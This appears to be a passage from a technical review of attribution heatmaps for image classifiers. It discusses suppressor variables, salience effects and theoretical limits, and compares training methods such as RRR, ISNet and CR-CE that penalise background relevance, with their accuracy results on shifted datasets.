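For a landbird on a day when n = 3, the bird input is 2 and the sky input is 3, so the classifier outputs −1 and correctly labels the image "landbird". With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign +2 to the bird and −3 to the sky, which puts 60% of the map's absolute value on the sky. The map describes the classifier correctly, since setting the sky to zero changes the output to +2 and the label to "waterbird". But it would be wrong to conclude from the map that skies differ between waterbirds and landbirds.

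In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues found that LIME, LRP, SHAP and several other methods gave importance to suppressors in simulated data. They argue that a highlighted feature should be statistically related to the label, since readers usually assume it is. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) extends the objection to faithfulness tests, which the sky in the example passes easily because they check whether changing a highlighted feature changes the output.

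*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that Shapley values may depend on how one defines the value of a partial set of inputs. If we replace missing inputs with zeros, the bird and sky again receive +2 and −3. If we instead use the average output given the visible inputs, they receive −0.39 and −0.61, so the sky's value is still larger in magnitude.

No method that receives only the classifier and the image can solve this in general, because the missing information is in the data. In a second dataset, the bird's brightness might be s plus some noise and the sky's −s plus separate noise of the same size. The best linear rule is again based on x₁ − x₂, so an image with inputs 2 and 3 gets the same output and the same map in both datasets, even though the sky predicts the label only in the second.

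The claim that survives is "the classifier uses this region", provided that changing the region really changes the output. "This region is informative about the class" needs separate evidence, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on that region alone. Taesiri and colleagues' classifier trained on ImageNet backgrounds is a test of this kind. The two questions can have any combination of answers:

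| | Changing the region changes the output | Changing it has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **The region alone predicts the label** | A cue the classifier uses, genuine or spurious | Information the classifier ignores |
| **The region alone does not predict it** | A suppressor, or an irrelevant influence | A region that plays no part |

A suppressor can still cause errors after a distribution shift. If the light on the sky varies independently of the light on the bird, subtracting the sky's light adds noise, and accuracy in the example drops to 59%, below the 63% achieved using the bird alone. If the light stops varying, the classifier remains perfect. Training it to ignore the sky would help in the first situation but might do harm in others.

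Wilming, Budding and colleagues concede that the effect of suppressors on real heatmaps is hard to estimate.

### Conspicuous regions

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution maps mainly follow conspicuous parts of the picture. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced version it appeared on half of each, and the third version had no watermark. For each version they trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

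They then made maps of the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They measured the *relative importance on the watermark* (RIW), which is the average absolute attribution per watermark pixel divided by the average per pixel over the whole image. An RIW of 2 means that the watermark's pixels received twice the average attribution. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) on the three kinds of test set and the RIW of integrated gradients on cat images.

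| Training images | AUC, confounded test | AUC, balanced test | AUC, no watermarks | RIW, watermark present | RIW, watermark absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 | 2.44 | 1.17 |

The networks trained on confounded images relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell by 13 points when it no longer matched the label. Yet their RIW was only slightly higher than that of the balanced networks. An edge detector that used no classifier had an RIW of 1.79, between the values for the two groups of networks.

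Clark and colleagues compared five methods: integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) and deconvolution (an older relative of guided backpropagation). The presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method, while the difference between confounded and balanced training accounted for only 2% to 3%. The training effect was consistent enough to detect in averages over many images, but someone looking at a single map could hardly have used it.

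They conclude that the salience of the image drives these attributions, largely independently of what the classifier has learned. Their evidence is strong that a highlighted watermark doesn't reveal a *learned* cue, but weaker that the maps are unrelated to the classifier's behaviour. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.898 on clean images but 0.847 on the confounded set, which contains the same photographs. The watermark must therefore have changed some of their outputs, even though that region was uninformative in their training data and they had never learned to associate a watermark with a class.

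Taking absolute values may also hide a real difference. A watermark that consistently favours "dog" and one that favours each class half the time can have the same RIW. Signed maps of the difference between the two logits might have separated the confounded networks from the balanced ones more clearly.

Another experiment reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 meant darkest instead of brightest. The pictures contained the same information, and newly trained networks classified them about equally well. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the RIW. The same happened with integrated gradients for two of the three kinds of training. These methods multiply by the input or by its difference from a zero baseline, so a bright watermark gets large values under the first encoding and small ones under the second. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP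 still gave the watermark more weight.

The study tested five methods at their default settings, using one small network design for this task. It did not test Grad-CAM or removal maps, so its results may not apply to every heatmap. But they suggest that LRP might have highlighted the photographer's tag in Lapuschkin and colleagues' study even if the classifier had ignored it. Editing the photographs gave better evidence of whether the classifier used the tag.

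### Cues without a location and objects used for the wrong reason

A heatmap shows where in an image a classifier's evidence lies, but some cues have no particular location. Suppose a classifier uses only the average redness of a photograph. Every pixel contributes to that average, so the attribution map of a uniformly tinted picture is flat. If a bird covers 15% of the picture, the background receives 85% of the attribution, which suggests that the classifier relies on the scenery. But replacing the background with another of the same tint would not change the predicted label, while changing the tint of the whole picture could.

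Clark and colleagues made brightness a confounding cue in one version of a dataset of 15,000 animal and 15,000 vehicle photographs by darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version had an AUC of 0.968 on similar images, but only 0.643 when dark and bright pictures were equally common in both classes.

The attribution maps did not show this reliance clearly, even when Clark and colleagues measured the share of attribution assigned to lightness rather than to hue and saturation. With four of the five methods, that share was higher for bright pictures and lower for dark ones, whether or not lightness had predicted the label in training. Deconvolution did better, since its lightness share rose for both dark and bright pictures, but only in the networks that had learned the cue. The drop in AUC was much easier to interpret than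 the maps.

Blur poses a similar problem even when it affects only the background. A heatmap may correctly highlight a blurred forest behind the subject, but a reader will probably assume the classifier is responding to the trees rather than the blur. Blurring or sharpening the same forest and checking whether the output changes would help separate the two explanations. This ambiguity may be one reason why blur was harder to detect than a tag in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiments.

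The opposite mistake can occur when a heatmap lies entirely on the object. If every waterbird in the training set were white and every landbird brown, a classifier could use plumage colour and ignore the beak, feet and body shape. Its background share would be zero on every image, and changing the scenery would not reduce its accuracy, but it would label a black cormorant "landbird".

Object masks can't reveal that a classifier relies on plumage colour, because the plumage is part of the bird, but recolouring the bird while keeping its outline would. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier studies of real classifiers that relied on texture or on people's skin tone. BagNets show how well a network can classify images without using the shape of the whole object. A classifier can therefore perform poorly on unfamiliar examples of the same object even when little of its heatmap falls on the background.

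### Whether maps remain faithful on unfamiliar images

Some properties of a heatmap hold for any image. For example, integrated gradients always sum to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline. This remains true under a distribution shift, but the shift can change which features the network responds to, and so what a high value means.

In Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments, heatmaps gave watermarks more weight for networks trained without them than for networks that had learned to use them (an RIW of 2.44 against 1.89 with integrated gradients, and 3.18 against 2.11 with one version of LRP). A new object in the background could therefore dominate a heatmap even if the classifier depends more on a familiar one. If the background's share of the heatmap rises on new images, part of the increase may come from unfamiliar or conspicuous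 content, so the rise alone doesn't show that the classifier has begun to rely more on scenery.

A heatmap can also look normal on an image the classifier wasn't trained to handle. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) gave a network images unlike its training data and compared its heatmaps with those from a network trained on that kind of image. In some settings the two looked alike. Both maps may outline the main object, although only one network has learned to classify it.

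Removal maps are also subject to missingness bias, meaning that the filler used to replace a region can itself affect the output. On a corrupted photograph, the corruption and the filler are both unfamiliar to the classifier, and their effects may not be additive.

A map can also stay the same under corruption without being faithful. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including convolutional networks and several kinds of transformer. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, gave stable maps but located objects poorly. A common faithfulness score barely distinguished the methods. The benchmark varies the network design rather than the source of the images, so it is only indirect evidence about distribution shift. But it shows why stability is a poor substitute for faithfulness, since an edge detector's maps can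 be stable too.

A more direct test would be to alter the highlighted regions in clean and corrupted copies of the same images, then check whether the map predicts the change in output equally well for both. The alterations would have to be realistic for each kind of image. Without the clean copies for comparison, a low score on the corrupted images might only mean that the method had never been faithful.

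### What an attribution leaves undetermined

Mathematics also limits what one map can show. In the invented example below, each of two classifiers adds a bird score of +3 to a score that depends on the water's brightness. The image has bright water, and the baseline is black.

| Water's brightness | Water's score, classifier A | Water's score, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
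| 0.5 | 0 | −5 |
| 1 (the image) | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients assign zero to the water in both classifiers because its score is the same in the image as in the baseline. Blacking out the water also leaves both outputs unchanged. The two heatmaps are identical and exactly correct, but they don't show how the classifiers respond to a new background. At dusk, with a brightness of 0.5, classifier A still outputs +3 for "waterbird", while classifier B outputs −2 and predicts "landbird".

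In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions sum to a change in output, and linear if the map for the sum of two classifiers is the sum of their maps. If the classifier could be any member of a sufficiently rich family, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing on some questions about its behaviour, including whether a small change to a feature would raise or lower the output.

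The theorem depends on its assumptions. If we already knew that the classifier was linear, for instance, the attributions and pixel values would determine how it responds to a change in any pixel that differs from the baseline. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to methods that lack completeness, such as Grad-CAM in most networks, though lacking completeness is not an advantage. And it doesn't mean that every map of a real classifier is useless, since trained networks may behave more regularly than the worst members of the family. Running classifiers A and B on a picture of the lake at dusk would distinguish them.

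## Training classifiers to move the heatmap onto the object

If the background share of a heatmap measures how much a classifier depends on the background, then training the classifier to lower that share should also make it more accurate on new backgrounds. But training might lower the share while the classifier continues to use the background, or reduce that dependence without changing the heatmap. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring accuracy on images with changed backgrounds.

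Most of the methods below add a term to the usual classification loss that penalizes heatmap values outside the object mask. They need masks for the training images, but not when the classifier is in use.

### Penalising gradients outside the object

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced an early version in *Right for the Right Reasons* (RRR) in 2017. Let xⱼ be a pixel value and pₖ the probability of class k. The penalty is

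Σⱼ (∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ log pₖ)²

where j runs over the background pixels. It pushes the classifier towards outputs that stay the same when a background pixel changes slightly. A later method, GradMask, uses the gradient of the difference between two logits instead. With two classes the methods are close relatives. If d is the difference between the logits and p the probability of the first class, then

∂/∂xⱼ (log p + log(1 − p)) = (1 − 2p) × ∂d/∂xⱼ

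The RRR penalty therefore vanishes when the classifier is undecided (p = 50%), however strongly the background affects d. GradMask has no such gap.

Gradients describe only the effect of small changes, so a network can satisfy either penalty by keeping its output nearly constant close to each training image, yet still change its output when a forest replaces a lake. Bassi and colleagues add that input gradients are noisy in deep networks, which makes them a poor target for training.

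### Suppressing relevance in the map of every class

Bassi and colleagues penalise LRP maps instead and call the resulting classifier an ISNet. Its loss is

(1 − P) × classification loss + P × (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂)

where P, w₁ and w₂ are weights chosen by the user. To compute L₁, they take the map's absolute values and divide them by the average value on the object. They then pool the background values into one number r, which lies between their average and their maximum. With the usual settings, L₁ for one map simplifies to ln(1 + r). Because of the division, the network gains nothing by shrinking the whole map. The second term, L₂, penalises maps whose total on the object becomes very small or very large.

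The penalty covers the maps of all classes. If it covered only the "waterbird" map, the network could use water to lower the landbird logit instead of raising the waterbird logit, with the same effect on the prediction. Pushing the background of every map towards zero also pushes the differences between maps towards zero, so the network can't evade the penalty by adding the same shift to all classes. This requires one LRP map per class for every training image, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes.

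To test the method, Bassi and colleagues added a circle, triangle or square to the background of each training image, matched to its label. They then tested the networks on images where the shape matched the label and on images where it corresponded to a wrong label. The table gives the average F1 scores for these two conditions as matching / misleading. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

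| Training method | Dog breeds | Chest X-rays | Facial attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 / 0.07 | 0.78 / 0.20 | 0.97 / 0.40 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps (GAIN) | 0.94 / 0.10 | 0.41 / 0.22 | 0.89 / 0.63 |
| RRR | 0.85 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.56 |
| One network cuts out the object, another classifies it | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.79 |
| ISNet | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

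The planted shapes had no measurable effect on ISNet. This is good evidence because the scores come from changing the images, not from the maps that training optimised. The network trained on Grad-CAM maps still relied on the shapes. Bassi and colleagues argue that such a network can learn to produce Grad-CAM maps with an empty background while the background still affects its output.

ISNet also did best on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. Its AUC was 0.952 for COVID-19 and 0.809 for tuberculosis, against 0.808 and 0.576 for an ordinary network of the same design. The two-network system reached only 0.833 and 0.667, although its classifier received nothing from outside the lungs except the outline of the cut-out. ISNet's lead over that system therefore probably doesn't come from ignoring the background better, and some of its lead over the ordinary network may also have another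 cause.

### Fine-tuning transformers with a few masks

Chefer and colleagues start from finished vision transformers and train them a little further, on three images from each of 500 ImageNet classes. Their relevance maps run from 0 to 1, and the loss on the map is

2 × (squared relevance on the background) + 0.3 × (squared shortfall from 1 on the object)

with both terms averaged over pixels. The second term is there because some maps marked only a few scattered spots on the object. A further term rewards the network for being confident in whatever class it already predicts. Without it, the maps came to resemble the object masks while accuracy collapsed, so a map in the right place is no guarantee that the classifier works at all.

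With the full loss, the accuracy of seven transformers changed as follows, on average:

| Test images | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.8 points |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | +5.8 points |
| ObjectNet (varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints) | +5.0 points |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | +2.7 points |
| Sketches | +0.9 points |

The gains were smallest on sketches, which usually have little or no background. This is expected if the method works by reducing dependence on the background. But ObjectNet also varies the object's pose, and the term that spreads relevance over the object could help with that. Masks made by an automatic tool worked as well as masks made by people.

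If the maps measured what matters for accuracy, the transformers whose maps improved most should also have gained the most accuracy. The two DeiT networks fit this prediction, as they had the smallest improvements in overlap between map and object mask and the smallest accuracy gains on ImageNet-A. The other five show no clear pattern. The largest network improved its overlap by 17 points and gained 7.4 points of accuracy, while another improved its overlap by 7.5 points and gained 8.1 points of accuracy.

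Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, object that a plain object mask treats all parts of the object alike. They have a language model list telling features for each class, such as a long beak, and a segmentation tool find them in the image. If Φ is the relevance of a pixel, their loss on the map is

−0.5 × (average of log Φ on the listed features) − 1.2 × (average of log(1 − Φ) everywhere else)

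They report better accuracy than earlier methods on five sets of unfamiliar images. Their features may include parts of the scene, such as water, which they describe as useful evidence for a duck. Using water is sensible for most photographs of ducks, but on Waterbirds it would preserve the correlation that causes the errors. The mask only reflects someone's decision about which correlations to trust.

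Methods that learn the mask and the classifier together, like that of Formby and colleagues, don't need hand-drawn masks, but they give up control over which region the mask keeps. If water predicts the label as well as the bird does, training the mask to keep whatever predicts the label won't favour the bird.

### A loss that treats all background evidence as harmful

Setpal and Liu change the classification loss itself instead of adding a separate penalty. They use ContrastiveCAMs, the maps of differences between classes described earlier. Let cᵢₖ be the value at cell i for the true class against class k. The standard cross-entropy loss is then

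CE = log Σₖ exp(−Σᵢ cᵢₖ)

so any cell that favours the true class lowers the loss, wherever it lies. Their *context-regularised cross-entropy* (CR-CE) treats the two regions differently:

CR-CE = log Σₖ exp(−Σ(object) cᵢₖ + Σ |cᵢₖ|)

In the background, evidence for the true class now raises the loss as much as evidence against it. The result is the cross-entropy that the network would have if every background cell counted against the true class. For the waterbird from the earlier examples, the values are:

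| Background | Bird cell | Background cells | CE | CR-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | +4 | −2, −2, −1 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Water | +4 | +2, +2, +1 | 0.0001 | 1.31 |

When every training waterbird appears on water, standard training includes only the second row, where the loss is already close to zero. CR-CE is as high in that row as on land. The network can lower it by weakening the background evidence or by strengthening the bird's. Once the bird's evidence is large enough, weakening the background evidence further barely lowers CR-CE, so the loss does not force that evidence to exactly zero.

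### Large gains on Waterbirds and small ones on ImageNet

Setpal and Liu fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on ImageNet, with CR-CE and several other methods. The shifted test images for Waterbirds-100 reverse the training set's pairing of birds and backgrounds. ImageNet-BG consists of ImageNet objects on replaced backgrounds. GALS steers Grad-CAM maps towards regions that a vision-language model picks out, and EBL penalises positive heatmap values in the background. The other two methods use masks but no heatmaps. CFA uses the masks to alter the network's inputs or features, and object-only training uses them to hide the background of every training image. All figures are percentages, from networks with 7 by 7 maps.

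| Training method | Waterbirds-100: background share | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, shifted | ImageNet-BG: background share | Accuracy, ordinary ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet-BG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.1 | 98.7 | 41.7 | 31.8 | 82.9 | 74.8 |
| GALS | 36.2 | 97.5 | 54.5 | 29.8 | 82.7 | 73.8 |
| EBL | 56.0 | 96.4 | 51.3 | 25.4 | 82.9 | 74.8 |
| CFA | 17.1 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 32.5 | 82.7 | 73.9 |
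| Object only | 22.5 | 91.2 | 61.7 | 32.9 | 80.2 | 72.9 |
| CR-CE | 12.9 | 94.4 | 73.3 | 14.9 | 81.9 | 75.8 |

On Waterbirds-100, CR-CE cut the background share from 46.1% to 12.9% and raised accuracy on shifted images by almost 32 points. On ImageNet-BG, it also cut the share by more than half, but accuracy rose by only one point. The ordinary ImageNet network was a standard download used without further training, while the CR-CE network had 20 more rounds of training. When Setpal and Liu trained both networks and used finer 14 by 14 maps, accuracy was 2.1 points higher with CR-CE (76.8% versus 74.7%).

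Part of the contrast between the datasets comes from how much room there was for improvement. On Waterbirds-100, the background always agrees with the label in training and always contradicts it in the shifted test. On ImageNet, the background is less closely tied to the label, and the ordinary network scored only 8 points lower on ImageNet-BG than on ordinary images. The background share also includes evidence that doesn't affect which label is predicted. If the object alone puts the right class well ahead, removing some helpful background evidence improves the heatmap without changing the predicted label.

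The drop in the share is weak evidence on its own, because CR-CE penalises the same maps from which Setpal and Liu compute the share, so a network trained with it will tend to have a low share. The CFA and object-only networks are more informative, since their training didn't target a heatmap. On Waterbirds-100, their shares still fell by more than half, and their accuracy on shifted images rose by 31 and 20 points respectively. On ImageNet-BG, their shares barely moved and their accuracy fell slightly. This pattern is the best support in these results for the idea that the share measures something real.

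There are clear exceptions, however. On Waterbirds-100, EBL raised the share while shifted accuracy rose by almost 10 points, though accuracy varied by 4 to 5 points between runs. On ImageNet-BG, it lowered the share by 6 points with no gain in accuracy. In the hardest version of Spawrious, a set of computer-generated images of dogs in various settings, GALS lowered the share from 44.8% to 28.1%, but accuracy fell from 81.5% to 78.7%. CR-CE lowered the share to 14.9% on the same version and raised accuracy to 87.5%.

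Setpal and Liu suspect that the older methods disappoint because they train on unfaithful maps, like those in the earlier picture examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because some of the shares above, which come from ContrastiveCAMs, fell for GALS and EBL without any gain in accuracy.

Even the network trained with CR-CE still used the background. Its accuracy on Waterbirds-100 was 94.4% on the usual backgrounds and 73.3% on shifted ones, whereas a network that ignored the background should do about equally well on both. Perhaps the remaining 12.9% background share was enough to change many predictions. Or perhaps information about the water reached the output through the bird's cells, whose receptive fields cover the whole picture. The loss rewards evidence in those cells, whatever its source, and such evidence would be counted as coming from the bird when the background share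 is calculated. Swapping the background and measuring how much the values in the bird's cells change would help separate these explanations.

A test on Hard-ImageNet supports the same conclusion. With the object greyed out, the ordinary network still named it correctly in 82.4% of images. Training with CR-CE reduced this to 50.1%, or to 37.1% with the finer maps. Guessing among the 15 classes would give about 7%. The outline of the grey area may explain some of the remaining accuracy above chance.

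Accurate masks also matter more than Setpal and Liu suggest. They shifted, rotated and resized the training masks until the overlap with the originals was only about 50%, and they describe the resulting loss as minor. It was minor on Waterbirds-100, where accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.6%. But accuracy fell to 74.9% on ImageNet-BG, losing almost all of the gain over ordinary training, and to 82.2% on the hardest Spawrious test.

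Results with other networks varied. A smaller ResNet-18 gained 4.2 points on ImageNet-BG. EfficientNetV2 gained 39 points on Waterbirds-100 but only 0.9 on ImageNet-BG.

### Better accuracy without a better map

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) challenge these methods most directly in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They expected that moving the heatmap onto the right anatomy would make X-ray classifiers more reliable, and they measured the heatmap's position and the classifiers' reliability separately.

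In the first task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one X-ray collection and 10% from another, and in the test these proportions were reversed. The second task was to detect pneumonia, with two X-ray directions in place of the two collections. Viviano and colleagues used the absolute gradient at each pixel as the heatmap. They kept as many of the strongest pixels as the expert mask contained, then measured the overlap as the area the two regions shared divided by their combined area, which is 1 for a perfect match.

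They compared RRR and GradMask with three methods that use masks but no heatmap. The first trains on images whose pixels outside the mask are shuffled. The second, ActDiff, shows the network both versions of each image and adds the penalty

‖o(x with shuffled background) − o(x)‖

where o is the network's list of features. The third trains a second network to tell the features of the two versions apart, and trains the classifier to prevent it from succeeding. The results are averages over ten runs, and an AUC below 0.5 means that the misleading cue made the ranking worse than chance.

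| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Second network | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

For pneumonia, GradMask produced the best heatmaps, but its AUC was no better than chance. Training on shuffled backgrounds produced the worst heatmaps and a much higher AUC than ordinary training. For enlarged hearts, the method with the best AUC produced heatmaps that hardly differed from those of ordinary training. Better heatmaps and better accuracy occurred together only on synthetic images, where the network had to count crosses and ignore a box in the corner.

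Viviano and colleagues conclude that saliency maps may not be a valid way to diagnose this kind of failure. Their evidence is strong for the absolute gradient maps they used, but weaker for heatmaps in general. Absolute gradients discard the sign and describe only the effect of tiny changes, so a map of actual contributions might have followed accuracy more closely. GradMask and RRR also optimise gradients, so they have the same limits.

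Their other suggestion, that the cause of a failure may have no location, is more important. If X-ray collections differ in contrast even inside the lungs, a penalty outside the mask leaves part of the cue in place. The methods that move heatmaps have succeeded most clearly on data where the cue has a definite location, such as the box in the corner, the painted shapes in the ISNet tests and, mostly, the scenery in Waterbirds.

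The results in the table are also a little better than a hospital should expect from any of the methods, because Viviano and colleagues chose settings on validation images with the same reversed proportions as the test images. A hospital would not have such images for an unforeseen shift.

### Changing the backgrounds instead

Another approach is to change the training images instead of the loss. Setpal and Liu added a copy of each training image with the object pasted onto a background from another class. On Waterbirds-100, ordinary training with these copies reached 90.6% on shifted images, compared with 73.3% for CR-CE. Combining them with CR-CE reached 92.6%. The largest improvement on this dataset therefore came from the added images, which require no heatmap. The combined result is close to the 91.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues found on the worst group when the background carried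 no information in training.

The same treatment lowered accuracy on ImageNet-BG from 74.8% to 72.8% and on the hardest Spawrious test from 81.5% to 43.0%. According to Setpal and Liu, the results differ because the pasted Waterbirds copies resemble the test set, while in harder tasks the network learns too little from a limited set of combinations.

That might explain a small gain on Spawrious, but hardly a loss of 38 points. The network may instead have learned to recognise pasted pictures. In the enlarged training set, an unedited picture always has its usual background and a pasted one never does. A network could rely on the background whenever it finds no signs of pasting, and the Spawrious test pictures have none. In Waterbirds every picture is a composite, so the network could not use this rule. Nobody seems to have tested this, but pasting some objects onto backgrounds from their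 own class would break the rule.

Hiding the background during training has a different drawback, because the classifier isn't trained on the real backgrounds it has to handle in use. Object-only training helped on Waterbirds-100 but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-BG. Performance can fall much further. When Bassi and colleagues tested a network trained on cut-out lungs on whole X-rays, its average F1 score fell from 0.645 to 0.217. In Viviano and colleagues' pneumonia task without the misleading correlation, training on shuffled backgrounds lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.50, which is chance level. ActDiff and CR-CE avoid part of this problem because they also train the network on complete images throughout.

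### When suppressing the background costs accuracy

In most of these experiments, accuracy fell on images that resembled the training data. CR-CE lost 4.3 points on Waterbirds-100 and 1.1 on ImageNet. On Hard-ImageNet, where the objects are small and the scenes are informative, it lost 4.4 points, or 7.3 with the finer maps. This would be expected from Janouskova and colleagues' objection, since the scene may be the best evidence for a tiny or half-hidden object.

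Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the backgrounds will change. Suppose a fraction q of the images in use are shifted and all errors are equally costly. Ordinary training loses 31.6 points to CR-CE on the shifted Waterbirds-100 images and wins 4.3 on the others, so CR-CE is the better choice if

31.6 × q > 4.3 × (1 − q)

which means that q must exceed about 12%. If only 5% of birds were in the wrong place, as in the original Waterbirds training set, ordinary training would have the higher average accuracy. On ImageNet the break-even point is about 54% with the coarse maps and 34% with the finer ones. Few users expect a third of their pictures to have replaced backgrounds.

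An average score may be the wrong standard if the rare images matter most, such as those of patients from a new hospital. Bassi and colleagues' tuberculosis classifier scored slightly lower than the ordinary network on X-rays from its training sources (an F1 score of 0.974 against more than 0.985) and much higher on X-rays from elsewhere (0.738 against 0.566). A hospital that buys such a classifier will use it on X-rays from outside the training sources, so the small loss doesn't affect it.
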